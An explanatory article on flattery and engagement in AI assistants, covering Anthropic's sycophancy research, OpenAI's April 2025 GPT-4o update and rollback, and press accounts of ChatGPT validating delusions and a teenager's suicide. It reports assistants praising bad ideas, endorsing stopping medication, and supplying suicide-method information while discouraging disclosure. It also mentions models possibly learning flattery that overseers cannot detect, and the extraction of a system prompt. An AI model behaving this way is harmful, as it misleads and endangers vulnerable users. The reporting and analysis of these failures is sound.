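# Ezra Klein, Casey Newton and other journalists on flattery and engagement in AI assistants

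## Ezra Klein's 2023 warning about chatbots paid for by advertising

Ezra Klein is an opinion columnist and podcast host at the New York Times and the founder of the news site Vox. Casey Newton founded and edits Platformer, a newsletter about technology and democracy, and hosts the Times podcast "Hard Fork" with the columnist Kevin Roose. Klein has argued since 2023, and Newton especially since 2025, that commercial pressure shapes how AI assistants (conversational products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI) treat their users. Much of the dispute is about flattery. One explanation is that assistants flatter because companies want to win and keep users. Another is that companies train assistants on people's ratings, so if people rate agreement highly, an assistant may learn to flatter even when nobody profits from it. The question is hard to settle because both explanations can be true.

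Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean an assistant's tendency to praise or agree with its user more than the facts warrant. Flattery is the praise; an assistant that drops a correct answer because the user objects is also sycophantic, though it hasn't flattered anyone. The word fits software awkwardly. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that it historically meant calculated insincerity for personal gain. That presupposes a person with motives, whereas in the commercial explanation it is the company that gains.

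Companies can measure both engagement and approval, which are easy to confuse. Engagement is how often and how long people use a product, for example how many return each day. Approval is a user's favourable rating of a single answer, such as a thumbs-up. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone can come back every night to a product whose answers they would rate poorly.

Personalisation means adapting answers to what the assistant has stored or inferred about a user, and memory carries facts about that user from one conversation into later ones. Without either, an assistant can still flatter users by agreeing with whatever they have just typed. Both features could help it tailor flattery and sales pitches more closely to the user.

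### How training on ratings can favour agreement

Most companies refine their assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the preference model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer a person would pick, and it scores new answers accordingly. The company uses that score as a reward signal to train the assistant toward high-scoring answers, and can combine it with other reward signals, each weighted differently. If raters pick a false answer because they miss the error, or because they like the answer anyway, the preference model learns to favor such answers.

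In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, first looked for this effect in five assistants of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test they asked a factual question, waited for the answer and replied that they didn't think it was right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. In another test they asked for comments on a poem or an argument, and the comments were more positive when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. Those models are long out of date, but the researchers also looked for a cause, and that work is less dated.

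The team took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's own rating data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that a rater prefers one answer from a weighted sum of the differences between the two. Each weight shows how much a feature counts when the others stay the same. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features. Its effect was modest, since no single feature shifted the probability by more than about 6%. Raters were also more likely to prefer an answer if it was more truthful.

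In another experiment, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one of them. They then had the preference model behind Claude 2 compare a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake with one that corrected it. The model rated the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the team had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so their errors came from being persuaded by good writing rather than from enjoying agreement.

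The paper does not show that ratings are the whole cause. When the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they tracked went down. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. In later work, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues measured 13 openly available models at successive stages of training. They found little giving way to user objections in the base models, which have only learned to predict text, but found it in every model that had gone through further training. That training includes imitation of example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result does not isolate the effect of ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also states that earlier explanations of how rating data makes a model more agreeable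 are incomplete.

Flattery can arise with surprisingly little financial incentive, which matters to the dispute about money. Sharma and colleagues studied rated answers, and their experiments involved no advertisers and did not measure how often people returned.

### The column of 26 February 2023

*The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* (Klein, 2023), a New York Times column of 26 February, opens with a remark the science fiction writer Ted Chiang made to Klein in an interview two years earlier. Chiang said that most fears about AI, and about technology generally, are really fears about how capitalism will use it against us. He was answering a question about superintelligent machines that copy themselves, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. His answer shifted attention from what a machine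 might do on its own to what its owner would do with it. Klein adds that governments should be feared too, since they can use AI for frightening ends and in many cases already have. But he thinks Chiang identified what the debate was missing, because people were asking what the technology could do when they should have been asking how companies and governments would use it and who would decide.

Klein's example was ten days old. Microsoft had built a chatbot into its search engine, Bing, using OpenAI's technology, and opened it to a small group of testers. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) described two hours with it. Roose brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people hide, and urged the chatbot to be as unfiltered as possible. It produced lines about wanting to be free and, when he pressed, about stealing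 nuclear access codes. After about an hour, it wrote that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage.

Klein found this less eerie than most readers did. Sydney was a system for predicting text. People have written many stories about sinister computers, Roose's questions pointed toward such a story, and the system supplied one. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, similarly compared the exchange to improvised theatre.

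This reading fits the first hour better than the second. Roose reports that he told the chatbot he was happily married, tried to change the subject, and finally asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him advice on rakes and then went back to talking about love. If it had been giving Roose exactly what he asked for, as Klein puts it, it would have kept talking about rakes. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the length and range of the conversation may have contributed to the chatbot's behavior. An error here would matter little to Klein's argument, though, because he uses the episode mainly to ask whom Bing was serving when it gave a journalist a good story and embarrassed its owner.

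AI researchers use the word "alignment" for the problem of getting a system to do what people want. Klein argued that this leaves open which people. He expected Microsoft, Google and Meta to patch their systems until the systems served the companies' interests. He thought the free demonstrations would end because the systems were expensive and shareholders were impatient, and that the technology would then become whatever made money, "perhaps at the expense of its users".

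As evidence that this had already started, he quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and formerly a leader of Google's AI ethics team. Mitchell thought language models were terribly suited to search because they are trained to make up things that look like facts, and that companies used them there anyway because search advertising is where technology companies make the most money. Klein adds that advertising is at its core persuasion and manipulation. He recalls that Roose had called Sydney "very persuasive and borderline manipulative", and says that language models "are built to persuade". That last premise is the weakest in the column, because training a model to sound human does not by itself give it the power to change what people buy.

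Tim Hwang, once Google's global policy lead for AI, doubted that online advertising had that power. His 2020 book *Subprime Attention Crisis* compares the market for online ads to the market for bad mortgages before the 2008 crash, with buyers paying high prices for something worth much less. In The New York Times' *Transcript: Ezra Klein Interviews Tim Hwang* (2023), from twelve days before the column, Hwang cites an estimate that 56% of display ads may never reach a person because of fraud, and a Google study in which 56% of delivered ads went unseen. He says 44% of the people who saw an early banner ad in 1994 clicked on it. The usual figure now is nearer 0.1%. He worried about what would happen to everything that advertising pays for once the buyers noticed.

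Klein worried that the ads would start to work, and he explained how more fully in the interview than in the column. A language model can write a new advertisement at almost no cost. Tracking data shows whether the person responded, and the model can use that response to write another. No company could afford to have human copywriters run separate experiments on each person, but software could. In the column, Klein described a Bing with access to "reams of my personal data" coolly manipulating him for whichever advertiser had paid the most.

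Hwang gave two reasons for doubt. First, a flood of polished advertisements does not necessarily persuade people, and he was not sure that OpenAI had found what the industry had spent decades looking for. Second, he thought that people might recoil, as they do when they buy a bicycle and then see bicycle ads for two months. An ad based on much closer knowledge of them might lose the company more in trust than it gained in sales. The early news from ChatGPT slightly supports him, judging by the headline of The Information's *OpenAI's First Advertisers Can't Prove ChatGPT Ads Work*, though the ads may be having an effect that advertisers cannot yet prove.

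Klein would feel better paying monthly for an assistant than using one that seemed free but sold his data and manipulated him. He did not trust the market to provide such an assistant, because companies funded by advertising might collect so much more data that their systems would win, regardless of the harm to society. So he ended with regulation and again amended Chiang, writing that fears about capitalism are mostly fears about our inability to regulate it.

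Newton discussed Klein's argument a month later, when more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter asking for a pause in developing the largest models. In Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, he presented Klein's column as a reason to think that speed was not the main problem, since a manipulative assistant funded by ads would be dangerous however fast it was developed. He called such criticisms "good and necessary" but still backed the pause. The same issue linked to a report that Microsoft had confirmed more ads for Bing's chatbot, which gave some support to Klein's view of where the money would come from.

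### From selling to flattering

Klein's column is about assistants that steer users toward products that advertisers have paid to promote. Such an assistant might push a brand of running shoe, and the user may end up buying something he did not want. Telling a user that his business plan is brilliant is different, because the praise sells nothing, at least not directly. The column does not predict that assistants would flatter people to keep them coming back, and a reader has to add several premises to reach that prediction.

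First, the company must earn more when people keep using the assistant. Advertising meets this condition because longer conversations leave room for more ads. Klein knew that other businesses also depend on people returning. In the interview with Hwang, he said he had conflicted feelings about blaming ads for the obsession with engagement. Netflix then made most of its money from subscriptions, yet its head had named sleep as a competitor, and the service started the next episode automatically. Hwang agreed that the pursuit of attention "introduces bad incentives no matter what the business model is".

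If they are right, the monthly fee that Klein recommends would remove the advertiser but still leave the company with a reason to please its users. That reason would be somewhat different, because a subscriber who talks to an assistant all night pays the same as one who asks a question and leaves, but costs more to serve. The company needs both to renew, but may or may not want more of their time.

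The argument also requires that flattery bring people back. The 2023 Anthropic paper cannot establish this because it measured approval one answer at a time. Someone who picks the more agreeable of two answers today may be sick of the assistant in a month, or may stop believing its praise, so testing this would take a study that follows people over time.

Finally, the incentive affects the model only if someone at the company puts engagement, or a proxy for it, into the reward signal or uses it to decide which version to release. This can happen without anyone intending flattery, as Hwang's account of the Like button suggests. He says social media companies have the button partly because it makes engagement easier to measure, and so makes ads easier to sell. A Like records approval, but people who buy and sell ads count it as engagement. Companies could easily count a thumbs-up under an assistant's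 answer the same way.

The timing also counts against advertising as the only explanation for the flattery. The update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering came in April 2025. The following January, The New York Times' *Will ChatGPT Ads Change OpenAI?* (2026) still described ads as on their way. OpenAI may well have had commercial reasons to please its users that spring, but it was not yet selling ads in ChatGPT.

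## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and how the press explained it

In the spring of 2025 ChatGPT ran by default on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier and revised several times since. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing a new revision to them on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) quotes Friday's post by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, who wrote that OpenAI had "improved both intelligence and personality". In its release notes, OpenAI called the changes in tone subtle and said it expected the model to be more proactive and better at guiding conversations. It had also adjusted when the model saved memories.

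Users noticed the praise. One described a joke business selling "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius and, according to the title of the user's Reddit post, recommended putting $30,000 into it. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, called this his favorite example in a 30 April post. Kevin Roose and Casey Newton discussed two other exchanges in *The Dangers of A.I. Flattery*, a 2 May episode of "Hard Fork". In one, a user announced that they had stopped taking their medication and had a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. In the other, Roose asked whether he was one of the smartest and most interesting people alive, and ChatGPT told him that he was.

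Screenshots don't show how often this happened, and some people were trying to provoke the model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions and got praise for clarity and self-trust. But someone who really had such delusions could have gotten the same reply by typing the same words.

The flattery had started before 25 April. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* connects complaints about an over-eager ChatGPT with an update of 27 March. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) includes a post in which Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". So the April update alone does not explain all of the flattery.

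Altman posted that on Sunday 27 April. Late that night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours, and on Tuesday 29 April it announced the rollback.

OpenAI gave its first explanation with the announcement, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It mentioned using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, but did not say what it had changed in this update. Willison called the post "relatively thin". OpenAI published a much fuller one on 2 May.

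### What OpenAI said went wrong

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good example answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

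For example, suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the model writes a frank answer and a flattering one. The main signal gives the frank answer a higher score, but the ratings signal does the opposite. Each answer's total score is a weighted average of its scores from the two signals.

| Invented scores | Main signal | Ratings signal | Total with 10% weight on ratings | Total with 50% weight on ratings |
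|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The frank answer wins easily when ratings carry 10% of the weight but loses when they carry 50%, even though the answers and their scores are the same. A company could raise the weight from 10% to 30% and still reward the frank answer, but above 37.5%, where the two totals are equal, it would reward the flattering one. Real training involves a great many answers and shifts the model's habits gradually. OpenAI has not published the weights it gives to these scores, so outsiders don't know how much it changed them.

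Nathan Lambert, a researcher who specialises in this kind of training and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks OpenAI probably trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down (*Sycophancy and the art of the model*, 2025). Such a model would learn from single answers rather than the usual pairs. He also thinks it proved too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to increase. He had long wondered who clicks thumbs-up at all. People click thumbs-down when they are frustrated, but the reasons for a thumbs-up are less obvious and may have little to do with whether the answer was good.

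Lambert also quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left by then. Schulman suspected that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. If he is right, thumbs ratings are riskier than the ratings in Anthropic's 2023 misconceptions experiment, where the raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves. A user who rates an assistant's opinion of their own business plan, for example, has a stake in the answer.

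OpenAI named changes to memory and fresher training data as possible causes alongside the new signal, and said that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Lambert points out that memory's effect is very hard to test, because every user has different stored facts and OpenAI would have to invent enough users to cover normal use.

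Mikhail Parakhin, who had run Bing at Microsoft, told another story about memory. He wrote that when his team first built a memory feature, they planned to let people see the profiles the model had made of them. People were "ridiculously sensitive" to entries such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles. He said this led to the extreme flattery training. Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, found the story convincing. OpenAI did not mention it in its own account, and Parakhin's time at Microsoft does not show that he had first-hand knowledge of what OpenAI did in April.

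### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, had experienced staff talk to it, and ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares their responses with everyone else's. The model did well on the test questions, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

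OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and on 2 May it called that decision "the wrong call". Franzen (2025), in *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, asked why a company would employ expert testers if it didn't give their judgment more weight than the crowd's. The question is fair, but his headline makes the testers' warning sound clearer than it was. Testers could dislike the model's tone without noticing that it would congratulate people for stopping their medication.

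The A/B tests had a more basic weakness because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings by flattering users would therefore do well on that part of the test. The experts' judgment was the only check that could easily have caught this, and OpenAI promised to block future releases based on such judgments "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

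The tests also measured "usage patterns", a phrase OpenAI did not explain. Lambert takes it to include the time people spend, which is a measure of engagement. If so, engagement could have affected which version people got, even though OpenAI did not list it among its training rewards. The May post does not give the usage figures or say how much they counted, and reporters learned more about these tests only later.

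### Newton's column of 29 April

Newton published *The AIs are trying too hard to be your friend* in Platformer on the day of the rollback, three days before OpenAI described the new reward signal. He begins by disclosing that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, which competes with the two companies he criticises, OpenAI and Meta. His main scientific evidence is a 2023 Anthropic paper.

Newton argues that the recommendation algorithms that increase social networks' usage and revenue also make people feel addicted and contribute to depression and other harms. He thinks assistants could be worse. Instagram and TikTok choose among things other people have made and have limited signals about what a user might want. An assistant asks users about their relationships and feelings, remembers some of the answers and uses them to write replies that make users feel understood.

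He then says that users "mostly prefer flattery", a stronger claim than the Anthropic paper supports. In that paper, agreement with a user's views had a modest effect on raters' preferences, and raters also preferred truthful answers. His other example is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. Meta had faced accusations of gaming it, and one theory was that the company had tuned a model to flatter the voters. Newton presents this as a theory, but it does identify a way for a company to benefit from flattery without relying on advertising or returning users, since a high ranking is good publicity.

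Meta had launched an app for its assistant, Meta AI, the same day. Jane Manchun Wong, a former Meta engineer, posted part of its system prompt, which included instructions to avoid being neutral unless directly asked and to "ALWAYS show some personality". A Meta spokesperson told Newton that the company wanted experiences that were "enjoyable and interesting for people" and was not trying to drive engagement. Newton questions whether there is really a difference between the two.

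Wanting people to enjoy an assistant is different in principle from wanting them to spend more time with it. A company that only wanted enjoyment would be satisfied if someone enjoyed ten minutes with the assistant and then closed it. The wording of the prompt fits either aim, so we would have to know what Meta measured when it chose that wording. Newton has good reason to be suspicious of Meta in particular, because it sells advertising. Axios' *In Meta's AI future, your friends are bots* (2025) made the same point a few days later, asking whose interest a chatbot serves when it knows the details of your life and its owner needs more of your time. OpenAI was not yet selling ads in ChatGPT, so the argument applies to it less directly.

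Newton notes that ChatGPT had praised a user who claimed to have solved the trolley problem by saving a toaster and sacrificing several animals. He also says the updates had brought it thousands of five-star reviews. He doesn't show that flattery caused the reviews, but they suggest that the people complaining on social media did not represent all users.

Newton sees three things that might keep companies from making their assistants too flattering. Excessive flattery brings bad publicity, as OpenAI had just learned. It also makes an assistant less useful, because one that always agrees will often fail to help, and users may switch to a competitor. Finally, companies could build models that judge when a person needs comfort and when they need correcting. Newton, for example, would like endless flattery on a bad day, but a referral to a professional if he ever thinks he is Jesus.

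Newton doubts that these will be enough, because they all require long-term thinking and the companies want short-term wins. He quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and had observed that algorithms at companies such as YouTube and Netflix tend to be "myopic and greedy far beyond what maximizes shareholder value". The quotation supports Newton's doubt but is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on profit. If companies chase easily measured numbers even when this costs them money, changing how they earn money might not stop the flattery.

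Publicity worked within days in April because anyone could see the problem in a screenshot. Newton is more worried about concealment. He argues that when people reward compliments and punish criticism, they are teaching models "to conceal their honest observations", and that this may make more powerful models harder to understand and control. OpenAI's account contains no evidence of concealment. The ratings may have changed what the model tended to write without giving it a franker opinion to hide. But if people punish a model only when they catch it flattering them, it could learn to flatter in ways they don't notice, whether or not it is hiding an opinion.

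The column ends with a forecast that assistants will become so addictive that the last decade's arguments about screen time will "look minor in comparison". On "Hard Fork" that week, Roose and Newton pictured a digital companion that texts people throughout the day and approves of them more than anyone they know. Roose saw the update as an early case of companies using flattery to bring people back more often. Neither had figures on whether flattered users came back, and the forecast is based mainly on the comparison with social media.

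### Other explanations in the press

Some early commentary blamed the system prompt. After the first fix, Willison asked for copies of the instructions from before and after, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted. The old version included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one had instructions to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison (2025) published the comparison on 29 April, and the next day he wrote that he had decided to believe that removing the "vibe" line was part of the fix, because OpenAI had not denied it.

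Stokel-Walker (2025) concluded in *How an embarrassing U-turn exposed a concerning truth about ChatGPT* (Guardian, 1 May) that what happened "wasn't really a bug. It was a feature." He took the leaked prompt as evidence that OpenAI had designed the model to mirror its users "in order to extend engagement".

The prompt does not mention engagement, so Stokel-Walker supplied that purpose himself. OpenAI later confirmed that the line had not caused the problem, as Willison recorded in an update to his post, and other observers said that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The mistake was understandable, because on 28 April Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, had written that the company "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", which sounds like an admission that the prompt was to blame. The new prompt was a temporary fix while OpenAI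 restored the old model.

In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) considered the model's training as well as its prompt. ChatGPT had called her outline ideas "a game-changer", which she enjoyed until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told her that a real solution would need substantial changes in how companies develop and train models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that simply training against flattery might only teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

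Sean Goedecke, a software engineer at a company that builds AI tools, called sycophancy the first "dark pattern" of language models, meaning a design that tricks people into doing something they would rather not do, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. He thought the backlash came because the new GPT-4o flattered people too heavily, at least for engineers who used AI all day, and that a subtler version might have pleased them. He also imagined a vicious circle in which someone believes the praise, publishes their "groundbreaking" blog post, gets ignored, and goes back to the assistant for comfort.

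Goedecke considers the flattery "largely deliberate", a way to do well on leaderboards and keep users. He originally argued, in part, that companies had been rewarding models for thumbs-up clicks from the beginning. After OpenAI's post of 2 May, he added a note that the company had apparently not trained ChatGPT on those clicks before. This also surprised Willison, since OpenAI had been collecting them for years. The late start weakens the idea that the thumbs signal was part of a long-running plan, and means that the signal cannot explain complaints from before the April update. Ordinary preference training is a more plausible explanation for those.

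Lambert disagreed most directly with the view that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only because of the reaction. He was surprised by how many respected people in AI believed this. He called the flattery "a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". People who train model behavior at the leading companies had told him that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar", and that they had more immediate problems, such as deciding when a model should refuse a request.

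But Lambert did not think the error would be easy to avoid. He describes preference tuning as an unsolvable problem that forces companies into trade-offs. They train one default personality for hundreds of millions of people with different needs, and the qualities that make a model pleasant to code with are hard to separate from those that draw people into unhealthy conversations. He asks whether the withdrawn model might have been a better assistant for most purposes and a terrible one only for personal reflection and debate. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that some users had liked the outgoing personality, especially for brainstorming, while others found it cringeworthy.

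### Deliberate engagement or a training error

For the flattery to have been deliberate, OpenAI must have wanted people to use ChatGPT more, expected flattery to achieve this, and trained for it. A mistake would require only that OpenAI wanted answers people would like and didn't notice that it was also rewarding flattery.

The documents from May 2025 support the explanation that the behavior was an error. In its post, OpenAI described a reward for approval of single answers and did not mention one for time spent or return visits. The behavior broke the company's published rule. Jang said it was unintentional and that her team "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the ratings.

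OpenAI wrote or supplied nearly all of this evidence, and a company in its position would rather admit to a mistake than to manipulation. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which former chief technologists of American regulators helped write, noted in July that OpenAI had not said who approved the release, how the update scored on its internal tests or what exactly it had changed afterward. Lambert's conversations provide some independent support, but the people who train a model may not be the ones who decide whether to release it. The rollback doesn't show whether OpenAI planned the flattery, because a company would withdraw an embarrassing update either way.

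An error can also have commercial causes. OpenAI chose to train the model on what users liked, and to release it for the same reason despite its experts' unease. Georgetown's brief adds that OpenAI had lost many safety researchers over the previous year and, according to the Financial Times, had cut the time and resources for safety testing that April. The brief does not show that more time would have caught the problem, since OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Still, competition could have made the company less careful even if no one there wanted the model to flatter users.

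As one remedy, OpenAI said on 29 April that it would give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction", but it did not say how it would measure this. Asking people a month later whether the advice had been good could reduce flattery. Counting how many still used ChatGPT would be much easier, but it could reward engagement more directly.

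## Harm, companions and advertisements, June 2025 to December 2026

About six weeks after OpenAI withdrew the April update, ChatGPT's flattery began to look harmful as well as embarrassing. On 13 June Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at The New York Times, published *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025). Its subjects included Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May, after a painful breakup, he asked it about the theory that we live in a computer simulation. ChatGPT told him that he was a soul planted in a false system to wake it. It advised him to stop taking two medicines and to have as little contact with people as possible, and he did both. He was soon talking to it for up to 16 hours a day.

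When Torres grew suspicious and told ChatGPT to stop "gassing me up", it replied that it had manipulated him on purpose and had done the same to 12 other people. He believed that too. Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who had tested chatbots as therapists, thought the confession was more sycophancy, since Torres now suspected a plot and ChatGPT was going along with him.

Hill also reported the death of Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old who had diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Taylor had used ChatGPT for years without trouble before that spring. He fell in love with a character he had met through it and came to believe that OpenAI had killed her. Police shot and killed him when he charged at them with a knife.

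John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, objected to Hill's opening claim that ChatGPT "distorted" Torres's sense of reality. Gruber (2025) saw plenty of evidence that ChatGPT had fed Torres's delusions but none that it had caused them. Torres and his mother told Hill that he had no history of mental illness that might explain the episode, but people can fall ill for the first time in middle age, and among 500 million users some will do so while using ChatGPT. Gruber is right about the cause, but feeding a delusion is still serious when it includes advice to stop taking medication.

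The replies Torres got were not unusual. Vie McCoy, the technology chief of a small AI research firm, gave 38 models prompts that suggested psychosis, such as a user's claim to be a god. GPT-4o affirmed the claims 68% of the time. Hill also describes an experiment with simulated users, in which models behaved normally with nearly everyone but manipulated the few who were susceptible. One model told a fictional former addict that a little heroin would be fine. The researchers had rewarded the models for favourable feedback from the simulated users, although Hill says they optimized for "engagement". The experiment therefore shows that a company could get this result by training for approval, without measuring how often people return.

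Long conversations seem to be a particular problem. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) summarizes a later report by Hill and Dylan Freedman on Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded over three weeks that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behavior at Anthropic, told the reporters that a chatbot deep in a long conversation can have trouble recognizing that what it is saying has become absurd.

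### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The Oman Observer's *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*, a reprint of Hill's Times report of 26 August, describes what his father found on his phone. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and had talked to it for months about ending his life. ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to tell someone and referred him to helplines, but it also gave him information about methods and, at important moments, discouraged him from letting his family find out.

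His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August, in the first known wrongful-death case against the company. They allege that OpenAI gave GPT-4o "features intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency". OpenAI replied that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. Jonathan Singer, an expert on suicide prevention, told Hill that suicide rarely has a single cause, and she also reported several other strains in Adam's life.

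The complaint's word "intentionally" is the hard part to prove. When someone mentioned suicide, an earlier version of ChatGPT gave a helpline number and would not otherwise engage. According to a member of OpenAI's safety team, experts advised the company that continuing to talk might help more, and users had found the abrupt stop jarring. OpenAI then trained the model to give the number and keep talking. This lengthens conversations, which a company seeking engagement would want, but there was also a clinical argument for it.

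### What the Times learned about the April tests

In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that "usage patterns" were among the things it had tested before releasing the flattering update, but it didn't say what they were. Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported what they were that November in The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

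Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update, kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and "were more likely to come back to it daily", according to four employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had begun tracking usage closely in early 2023, when some colleagues still wondered why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become "an important measuring stick".

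So OpenAI considered both users' approval and their return visits when choosing which model to release. Its use of return visits is the best evidence so far for the commercial explanation, and is more specific than anything Newton had when he wrote his April column. But the Times attributed the flattery to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked, which agrees with OpenAI's own explanation. It did not report that OpenAI had trained the model on return visits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* went further than the Times, saying that OpenAI had optimized the chatbot "specifically to boost interaction rates".

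Choosing which version of a model to keep can matter as much as training. If engineers make 20 versions with slightly different training recipes and keep the one people come back to most, they favor whatever brings people back, even if no reward signal measures it. The article gives no figures for how much return rates differed and does not say whether HH would have been chosen on users' preferences alone. It also cannot show that flattery brought people back, because HH may have differed from the other versions in several ways and OpenAI was also working on memory at the time.

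Four employees described a second fault in the process. OpenAI had used an automated tool to assess from conversations whether people were enjoying them, and the tool sometimes counted it as a success when the chatbot expressed emotional closeness. A lonely person might well be happier after such a message, but the tool could not measure whether it was good for them.

The investigation also makes the decision to release HH look worse than it did in May, when OpenAI said its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. The team thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users too much. The company released it anyway because, in the reporters' words, "performance metrics won out over vibes".

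The rollback fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was one of the updates Altman had called "too sycophant-y". The company kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. Adam Raine died two weeks before HH came out, and Torres's conversations about the simulation began in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. The worst cases therefore can't be blamed on the few days of HH, because they happened with versions that OpenAI considered good enough to keep.

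The New York Times discloses in the article that it has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, which both companies deny. Readers may want to take the suit into account, especially since many of the article's sources are anonymous. OpenAI had already published the central point, so readers don't have to rely on the newspaper for it.

### Time spent and return visits

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, posted on 4 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention". It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. But it also said it tracks how regularly people come back, which it takes as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful.

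Both statements can be true, since time and returns are different measures of engagement. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe every evening and leaves after a minute scores high on returns and low on time. But people also return to things that are bad for them, and that person and Torres would both count as daily users. OpenAI's denial covers time, which people associate with social media, but not returns, the measure the company used in April.

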